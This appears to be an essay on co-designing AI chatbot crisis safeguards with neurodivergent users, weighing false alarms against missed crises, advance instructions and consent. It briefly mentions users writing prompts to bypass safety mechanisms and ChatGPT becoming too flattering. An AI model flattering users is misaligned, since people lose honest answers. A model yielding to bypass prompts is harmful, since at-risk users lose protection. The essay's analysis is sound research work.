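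Users had mixed opinions of the plan. Of the 19 who answered a satisfaction questionnaire, 13 (68%) were satisfied. Only nine of 22 (41%) gave it a usability score of at least 68 out of 100, the level the team had set in advance, and the average was 61. Rodgers and colleagues reply that the usability scale gives higher scores to tools that people can finish quickly and alone, whereas these participants wanted time and support. That is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had said so before seeing the scores. Participants also asked for different versions, more prompts and easier navigation, so the focus groups had evidently not identified everything users wanted.

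The trial's designers wanted to know whether a full trial was possible, and concluded that it was. Their trial was too small to show whether the plan prevents self-harm, and wasn't meant to. The evidence on suicide prevention for autistic people is still thin. *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and experiences of interventions to reduce suicidality*, a review of that evidence, found 18 studies of interventions, only five of them about safety planning.

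Researchers kept control of the project, so the focus groups were probably closer to consultation than to partnership. Even so, the focus groups changed the wording, format and pace of a tool that people use when they are suicidal. This makes it hard to argue that crisis safeguards are too dangerous to discuss with autistic adults, including those who have been suicidal. However, the trial excluded anyone with current psychotic symptoms, and about two thirds of the participants had been to university, so it provides little evidence about how to involve people who are very ill or have intellectual disabilities.

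### Participation as decoration and as unpaid work

Critics of participatory AI think many such projects mainly make companies look good. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They also argue that much of what people contribute to AI is work, whether or not anyone recognises it. For example, someone who picks out traffic lights to prove they are human may be labelling images for a company without pay.

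The autistic Reddit users do similar work when they rewrite prompts until ChatGPT sounds less neurotypical. They do it for themselves and each other, so it isn't exploitation in any simple sense, but they are repairing a product that many of them pay for. Glazko and colleagues also complain that the burden of adapting falls on the user. If a company asked these people to explain their methods without paying them, it would get skilled advice that it would normally buy from a consultant.

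Pay doesn't guarantee influence, though. Arnstein describes mayors who privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to silence them. Officials could also appoint a few "worthy" poor people to a board where established members would always outvote them. A company's advisory council carries the same risk if the company chooses its members and can ignore their advice without explaining why.

People outside a project sometimes have more power than those inside. When the British autism study Spectrum 10K began recruiting in 2021, so many autistic people objected to its aims that the researchers paused the study to seek more advice, according to The Transmitter's *Six steps to engaging in participatory autism research*. The objectors had no seats on the project and no formal veto. But public protest can stop a project without settling what should replace it, and it works badly for safeguards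 that users can't see, such as a switch from one AI model to another.

I think modest consultation can be worth more than its critics suggest, though they are right that a company deserves no credit merely for holding a focus group. Fifteen autistic adults in focus groups helped to improve a suicide safety plan, and their advice would have been just as good if it had counted only as consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. In practice, the alternative is often to ask nobody. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reports interviews with people who build human-like AI. One developer believed that neurodivergent people need a robot to motivate them, and another suggested "extra persuasive intervention tools" for them. A third expected neurodivergent users to find a chatbot very friendly because it could already cope with spelling mistakes by people learning English. None of the three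 had studied what neurodivergent users needed, and a single conversation with such users might have corrected them.

### Better outcomes or only satisfied users

Satisfaction is the easiest result to measure, but it can mislead. One developer in *I Hadn't Thought About That* noticed that neurodivergent people showed "an outsized appreciation" that anyone was designing for them at all. People used to being overlooked may give a mediocre product a good score, or thank a company for a meeting that changes nothing.

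AASPIRE came closest to measuring an improvement in people's lives, since its patients reported fewer barriers to healthcare. Anthropic measured bias in a model's answers, which is useful but doesn't show that any disabled person got better help. Nobody measured whether a safeguard designed with neurodivergent people produces fewer false alarms or catches more emergencies.

None of the projects compared a design made with neurodivergent people to a version made without them. Even a full trial of the adapted safety plan might not do this. The pilot compared the plan with usual care, so a larger trial with the same comparison could show that the adapted plan works, but not that it works better than the standard one. To find that out, researchers would have to give some autistic adults the standard plan.

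The claim that participation produces better safeguards depends on such a comparison, although the argument from justice does not. For now, that claim rests on specific changes, such as the new wording in the safety plan, which seem sensible but whose effect nobody has measured.

The table below leaves out pay, because a project's funding doesn't show what each participant received. The rungs are approximate.

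| Project | Who set the question | Who could change or veto the result | Rung | What changed | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASPIRE toolkit (Nicolaidis and colleagues) | Academics and autistic adults | All partners, by consensus | Partnership | Research materials, way of meeting, a public toolkit | Barriers to care, confidence and satisfaction, before and after |
| OutsideTheBox (Frauenberger and colleagues) | Researchers, then each child | Child and researchers, for that child's object | Partnership | Nine individual objects | Each object's value, judged with the child |
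| Diaries of heavy users (Glazko and colleagues) | The neurodivergent authors | The authors, but only for the study | Citizen control | Tone of the diary chatbot | The authors' own experiences |
| Mentra chatbot (Hall and colleagues) | Researchers | Mentra | Consultation | Recommendations for designers | Mismatches between answers and users |
| Public-input constitution | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | Consultation | A principle on disability for Claude 3 | Bias in a research model |
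| Adapted safety plan (Rodgers and colleagues) | Researchers | Researchers, after focus groups | Consultation, with some co-design | Wording, format and pace of the plan | Satisfaction, usability and whether a full trial is possible |

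## How to co-design a safeguard with neurodivergent users

A company that wanted to share decisions about a crisis safeguard with neurodivergent users would have no finished example to copy. It could, however, combine methods that people in healthcare, autism research and software design have tried separately. Suppose a crisis detector flags "I can't do this any more", and the assistant shows a helpline number instead of its advice about the job. Autistic users have complained about this interruption, and the company decides to redesign it with them. It could work in this order:

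1. State the harm, and the rules that are not open to change.
2. Recruit a panel that includes people the safeguard has failed in different ways.
3. Agree on pay, on ways of taking part and on who decides what.
4. Choose a balance between missed crises and false alarms.
5. Draft several versions and test them.
6. Publish the results and the reasons, and set a date for a review.

### What is open to discussion

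The company's brief to the panel should describe two harms: some people in danger get no help, and some people who are not in danger lose the help they asked for. If it mentions only suicide, anyone who complains about false alarms will seem off topic. The brief should also specify what the safeguard assumes people are vulnerable to, such as acting on suicidal thoughts that night.

Some rules should stay fixed, such as the refusal to give instructions for suicide, and others are required by law. The list of fixed rules should be short and give a reason for each, because the company has made these decisions without the panel. If one rule is that a helpline number must replace the answer whenever the detector triggers, the panel can only discuss the wording, and the company is consulting the panel rather than co-designing with it.

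### Whom to recruit

The panel needs both people whom the detector wrongly interrupted and people who were in real danger when an assistant missed it or made it worse, because they will often want opposite things. The company can invite anyone who replies to a crisis message with a correction like "I meant my job", without asking about a diagnosis. Users who gave up on the assistant won't see that invitation, so disability organisations and clinics should circulate it too.

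Recruitment tends to favour people who find meetings and forms easy. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* found that a third of the studies it covered had not involved autistic people, and that fewer than 1% had co-researchers with complex support needs. Even Rodgers and colleagues' trial of the adapted suicide safety plan had a narrow sample. 94% of its 49 participants were white, and their average age at diagnosis was 31. People diagnosed as children may have had very different experiences of professionals who wanted to protect them. *Eight principles of neuro-inclusion*, written by an autistic researcher, recommends deliberately including non-verbal communicators, women, non-binary and transgender people, and people of colour.

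When someone cannot easily take part alone, designers can try several kinds of support before asking a relative to answer for them. *Communication in Autistic Adults* lets people complete studies independently, with a supporter they trust, or with help from staff, and accepts a proxy for adults who cannot report for themselves. *Aligning Biomedical Research With Neurodiversity to Support the Metabolic Health* is stricter and would use proxies only when someone cannot participate directly even with support.

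A panel of about a dozen neurodivergent users could make the decisions, while several hundred others test the drafts. The panel can get to know the problem well, but it is too small to show how often a message confuses people who need a lot of support.

### Pay, formats and control

The company should pay panel members what it would pay a consultant, including for reading time, and ask how they want to receive the money, since extra income can affect some disability benefits. Members should be able to speak on a call, type in a group chat or reply in writing over several days. The last option suits people who need time to work out what they think, and prevents the fastest talkers from settling questions before others have contributed.

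Some members will have been suicidal and may find the subject painful. Before their trial began, Rodgers and colleagues had each participant complete a wellbeing plan that named a trusted person to contact if the researchers became worried. A company could do the same, and agree with each member beforehand on what would justify contacting that person.

Everyone should also know who controls which decision before the work starts. One possible division is this:

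| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Refusing to give instructions for suicide | Company, on clinicians' advice |
| The smallest share of real crises the detector may catch | Company and clinicians, after hearing the panel |
| The balance between missed crises and false alarms above that minimum | Panel |
| Whether a question comes first, whether the answer stays on the screen, and the wording | Panel |
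| Default settings | Panel, using results from the larger test group |
| Emergency changes | Company, for 30 days, after which the panel can reverse them |

Under this arrangement, the panel could decide that a helpline number should not appear after an ambiguous message about work. The company could still act quickly if an update went badly wrong, as OpenAI had to when ChatGPT became too flattering, but it couldn't make a permanent rule that way.

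### Missed crises and false alarms

The panel's hardest decision is how easily the detector should trigger. Suppose the company has a broad version and a narrow version. All figures here are invented. Out of 100,000 conversations, each with a different person, 200 involve a real crisis. The broad version catches 90% of the crises and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,800 conversations. The narrow version catches 85% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

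| Invented results for 100,000 conversations | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Real crises caught | 180 | 170 |
| Real crises missed | 20 | 30 |
| People wrongly interrupted | 1,996 | 499 |
| False alarms for each crisis caught | 11 | 3 |

If the company chooses the narrow version, it misses ten more crises and wrongly interrupts 1,497 fewer people, or about 150 fewer for each extra crisis missed.

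In both versions, most interruptions are mistakes because crises are rare. OpenAI calls conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicide "extremely rare". If 20 of the 100,000 conversations involved a crisis, the broad version would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 2,000 people, or about 111 for each crisis caught.

An average can also hide who receives the false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of the conversations are with autistic users who are not in crisis, and the broad version flags 6% of these conversations because of how the users write. It would wrongly interrupt 120 of them instead of 40, but the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.08%, which the company probably wouldn't notice. An autistic user who had one conversation a day would get about 22 needless crisis messages a year.

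The fewest possible alarms may not be best for autistic users. Rodgers and colleagues cite a British study that found evidence of possible autism in 41% of people who died by suicide, although only an estimated 1–2% of the population is autistic. The comparison is loose because the 41% figure covers possible autism, but missed crises may also affect autistic people more than others.

#### Why engineering cannot settle the choice

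Engineers can sometimes improve a detector so that it misses fewer crises and also makes fewer wrong interruptions, and they should do that first. They will still have to set a threshold, and they can't determine by measurement how many wrong interruptions to accept in order to detect one more crisis.

The narrow version misses ten more crises than the broad one, but not every missed crisis ends in death. If the interruption led one in ten people in crisis to get help they would not otherwise have got, the broad version would help one more person and wrongly interrupt 1,497 more. Someone who thinks an interruption only wastes ten seconds would readily accept that. But if one in every hundred wrongly interrupted people learned to hide their distress from the assistant, about 15 people would be harder to reach if they were ever in danger, and the narrow version might be safer. These rates are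 invented too, and the real ones are unknown.

Panel members can explain what they lose when a safeguard interrupts them by mistake, and whether it would make them say less next time. Autistic users may have turned to the assistant because seeking other help was too burdensome in some way. One person quoted by Ma and colleagues works through difficult emotions with ChatGPT so as not to "overburden the people I love". Telling this person to call a friend would send them back to the problem they were trying to avoid.

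Clinicians know more than users about what tends to happen after a warning sign and which questions reveal danger. They also see the value of contact with other people, which a user in distress may discount. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health experts, who regarded human connection as essential to getting through a crisis. The researchers had also heard from users with nobody to turn to, so they propose, as a compromise, that an assistant should make a person readier to take a positive step, such as contacting somebody, while calming any impulse towards a dangerous one.

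The company has the data, and it should show the panel the results for a range of thresholds, not just the one it prefers. It also knows what human reviewers would cost and which errors could get it sued. These are legitimate considerations, but the panel can weigh them fairly only if the company discloses them. If a company lawyer prefers more helpline messages, the company shouldn't present that preference to the panel as a clinical finding.

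With that information, a panel could reasonably choose either version. The choice is a judgement about values, and people who will live with both kinds of error have a better claim to make it than an engineer working alone.

### Asking before redirecting

The panel may not have to accept the trade-off in that form, because how much a false alarm harms the user depends on what the assistant does next. The assistant could ask the user a direct question first, as Kaveladze and colleagues recommend.

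Suppose the broad version makes the assistant ask a plain question about suicide, and the assistant gives the helpline number only to people whose answers don't rule out danger. Suppose also (these rates are invented as well) that 95% of the wrongly flagged people clear the matter up in one reply, and that one in ten of the people in crisis says they are fine. Then about 100 of the 1,996 wrongly flagged people and 162 of the 180 people in crisis get the number. Compared with the narrow version, eight fewer people in crisis get it, and about 400 fewer people get it needlessly. Some people in danger will still deny it, but the assistant has at least raised the subject and can keep paying attention to what they write.

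The question also burdens the nearly 2,000 people who are not suicidal but have to answer it. Panel members could say whether it feels insulting, and whether "Are you safe?" is clear enough for someone who takes words literally and might think it refers only to their immediate physical surroundings.

Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that after a worrying answer, the assistant could rehearse a call to a crisis line with the user, which might help someone who dreads phone calls. But they think the assistant should recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

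### Settings that users control

Users want different things, so the company could let them change how the safeguard works. Several of the autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted a menu where they could enter information about themselves instead of leaving the assistant to infer it. One wanted to list traits and current goals. Another suggested separate modes, in which the assistant would answer as if to an autistic or a non-autistic person.

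For crisis messages, settings based on traits and needs make more sense than settings based on diagnoses. A user could choose "take my words literally", "ask me one question at a time", "offer text services before phone numbers" or "tell me before you change models". These settings would also help people who have no diagnosis or don't want to disclose one, and the company wouldn't have to decide what every autistic person needs. Li and colleagues favour condition-specific design, which makes sense where a diagnosis changes what a warning sign means, as it can with bipolar disorder. Users who want that could add their diagnosis.

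A menu still requires people to know what they need. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) suggest that the assistant instead regularly ask what is helping and what isn't, much as psychiatrists do when they adjust a drug dose. It could show its answer in another style and let the user pick. Someone who doesn't know whether they prefer blunt or gentle messages can judge two examples more easily than a page of options.

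#### A control for caution and opportunity

In the audit by Wohn and colleagues, assistants often advised users who disclosed autism to stay at home. The researchers suggest a slider that would let a user ask for more comfort or more encouragement to try things. Engineers could build it with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal workings to strengthen or weaken a particular behaviour. A user who disliked the first answer could move the slider and ask again.

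The slider suits questions about parties and dates. It should probably not affect crisis detection, because someone who asked for encouragement to go out more has not asked the assistant to ignore signs of suicide. Wohn and colleagues also worry about the burden of choosing, since people who ask for help may not know what kind they want.

They suggest a more modest feature that shows the user how the model's possible answers divide. For example, the assistant could say that it would recommend resting in seven out of ten attempts and going out in the other three. Participants found charts of similar splits useful for judging the advice. Users would see from the split that the question was close, but they might mistake the numbers for the odds of a good evening.

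### Instructions given in advance for a crisis

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who has had mental health crises writes down, while well, how they want others to treat them in the next one. Pendse and colleagues propose something similar for AI assistants. Users who opted in would describe the behaviour that shows they are in crisis and say what helps, such as a reality check or a reminder to talk to someone they trust. David Mohr, a co-author of the paper, advises OpenAI as a member of its expert council.

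The person who sent the night message might write: "When I say I can't do this any more, I usually mean work. Ask me once whether I'm thinking about suicide. If I say no, carry on. If I say yes, give me a service I can text, and suggest that I message my sister." OpenAI's Trusted Contact covers only the part about the sister. These instructions also address false alarms and specify the kind of service this person would use.

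#### What trials of advance directives found

The evidence from psychiatry is encouraging but uneven. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had been admitted to hospital against their will in the previous year. Half received an advance directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. The rest received their usual care.

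Over the next year, 27.0% of the people offered this help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the others. Those offered help also reported fewer symptoms and a greater sense of control over their lives. The share with any psychiatric admission hardly differed, at 35.7% and 39.9%. The offer therefore seems to have reduced coercion more than it reduced hospital admissions overall.

It is less clear that the documents themselves made the difference. Of the 196 people offered help, 107 completed a directive, and only 29 used it in a crisis. The group had 26 fewer people with compulsory admissions than the comparison group. The documents could explain that whole gap only if they had prevented a compulsory admission nearly every time they were used. Talking to a peer worker or thinking through the warning signs probably helped as well.

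*Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) compared 212 outpatients in the Netherlands with psychotic or bipolar disorders who made a crisis plan with a patient advocate, made one with their clinician, or had no plan. The plans had no significant effect on voluntary admissions, emergency compulsory admissions or emergency visits. However, 26% of patients without a plan had a court-ordered admission, compared with 16% of those who made a plan with an advocate and 10% of those who made one with a clinician. The plans weren't legally binding, so staff could depart from them.

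CRIMSON, an English trial with 569 participants, did not repeat the reduction in compulsory treatment that a smaller trial of similar plans had found. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes this to clinicians not engaging with the plans. In the smaller trial, a senior nurse whom most of the teams knew led the process, while CRIMSON used less senior people whom the teams didn't know. This explanation came after the results, but it fits the Dutch experience, where a researcher had to send clinicians an average of five reminders to finish a plan. Across five trials, a meta-analysis cited by Tinland and colleagues found that advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%.

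#### What would carry over to an assistant

None of these trials involved an assistant, and compulsory admission is far more serious than an unwanted crisis message, but the results suggest how to avoid some mistakes. In the French trial, researchers explained directives to the comparison group, who were also free to write one, but only 7% did, compared with 55% of those offered a peer worker. If a company just adds a page of crisis instructions to the settings, most people who could benefit will probably never fill it in. Paid neurodivergent peer workers could help users write instructions, perhaps in a shared text chat. The Dutch plans took a median of two hours with an advocate and three with a clinician, but an instruction about one type of message should take much less.

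Engineers can make an assistant check the user's instructions every time, which is an advantage over a busy hospital. But they also have to give those instructions priority over the default detector. If the detector silently overrides them, the user is in the same position as a patient whose clinician never opened the plan.

Instructions also go out of date. About a third of the participants in the trial by Rodgers and colleagues had previously made a suicide safety plan, but none was using one when the trial began. An assistant could ask every few months whether the sister is still the right person to contact.

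### Five conditions for consent

A setting or an advance instruction makes a safeguard less paternalistic only if the user has really agreed to it. Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021), in *Yes*, applied feminist ideas about sexual consent to social media and concluded that consent should be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. Wohn and colleagues apply these conditions to what people disclose to an assistant, and they work for crisis safeguards too:

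- Consent is voluntary if nobody pressures the user into giving it. An emergency contact that people must supply before they can open an account fails this test.
- It is informed if the user knows what the company will store and how it will affect the answers. A secret model switch fails.
- It is revertible if the user can change their mind. Wohn and colleagues would let people exclude a single message from the assistant's memory without deleting the conversation.
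- It is specific if agreeing to one thing doesn't commit the user to another. Im and colleagues give the example of intimate photos, where sharing one with a partner is not permission to pass it on. Agreeing to see a helpline number is likewise not agreeing to a message to one's sister.
- It is unburdensome if both agreeing and refusing are easy. A user who would lose their preferred model by declining a safeguard is under pressure to accept it.

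These conditions can conflict. A specific instruction takes longer to write than a general one, and having to answer six questions before getting help is a burden. Im and colleagues warn that complicated consent steps everywhere would impose "extraordinary costs" on users. A company could ask for specific consent where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as contacting a relative, and use a simple switch for changes to wording.

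If a user has to wait before cancelling a crisis instruction, they can't withdraw consent immediately, so they should choose the length of the delay while they are well. Im and colleagues want consent to be enthusiastic as well as revertible, but enthusiasm is too much to expect for a crisis message.

Crisis instructions are also sensitive data. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) criticizes mental health services for often considering consent to data collection only after harm, as a result of court proceedings. The company should therefore promise from the start not to use the instructions to advertise or to keep people talking.

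Many users will never open the settings, so they will have agreed to nothing, and the default has to be defensible without their consent.

### Testing, publishing and reviewing

To test the detector, someone has to decide which conversations were real crises, a step the invented example skipped by treating the answer as known. Clinicians and neurodivergent panel members should label the same sample without seeing the other group's labels. If clinicians mark "I'm done" as suicidal and autistic members think the writer has finished a task, the company has found a likely cause of false alarms before training the detector on it.

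The company should then randomly assign some users to the panel's version and others to the existing one, with the same fixed rules for both. This would supply the comparison that past participatory projects lacked. To distinguish reliably between detectors that catch 90% and 85% of crises, the company would have to test each on roughly 700 real crises, which would require about 350,000 conversations per detector at the invented rate. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage that, but a small one could not.

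The test should measure both kinds of error, whether people carry on talking, and whether they find help. Pendse and colleagues suggest questionnaires from mental health research that could show whether a feature makes people feel more in control without making them less willing to use the service. The company should report results separately for people who have said they are autistic and for those who need more support, much as Meng and colleagues did for levels of impairment.

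The developer should publish the error rates, the version the panel chose, the objections of members who disagreed and the reasons for overruling any of them. A review every six months would be sensible, with an extra one whenever the model is replaced, because a new model may respond differently to the same message.

Users outside the panel need a way to make complaints that someone will act on. Pendse and colleagues propose a dedicated team that would investigate reports of distressing conversations and tell the user what went wrong. A button marked "this message was a mistake" would be a good start, provided someone reads the reports.

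### How the process can fail

A panel of one type of user can miss what other users need, even if its quick agreement looks like success. If everyone is a confident writer who was diagnosed as an adult and dislikes crisis messages, they may choose the narrow version in a single meeting. The problem will show up later, when complaints fall among people like them but not among users who need more support, or when nobody on the panel can describe a crisis that the assistant missed.

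A company can easily check whether its settings are too hard to find. If they are, few people change them, false alarms hardly fall, and most of the people who do change them were already good at getting what they wanted from the assistant. The company should then offer the relevant setting as soon as someone says that a crisis message was a mistake, rather than claim that users are happy with the default.

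When consent becomes a burden, people abandon the form halfway or accept everything within seconds. Pendse and colleagues point out that many people in distress turn to chatbots because they are easy to use, so extra steps could drive away the people the safeguard is meant to help. Pendse and colleagues also review studies in which users felt shocked and rejected when safety mechanisms cut them off, and some wrote prompts to get around the mechanisms. Bypassing a safeguard is dangerous for anyone who really is at risk, so a rise in such prompts after launch should count as a design failure, even if the number of crisis messages looks reassuring.

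A company can overrule a panel without saying so, which is hard to see from outside. If the panel chooses the narrow version of a safeguard, the company can call the choice "under review" for months and then release the broad one. It can also release the narrow version and change the threshold weeks later on legal advice. The company may have good reasons to overrule the panel, but it should have to give them. A public log of each recommendation, the company's reply and every later change to the threshold would let panel members check whether the safeguard in use is still the one they agreed to.
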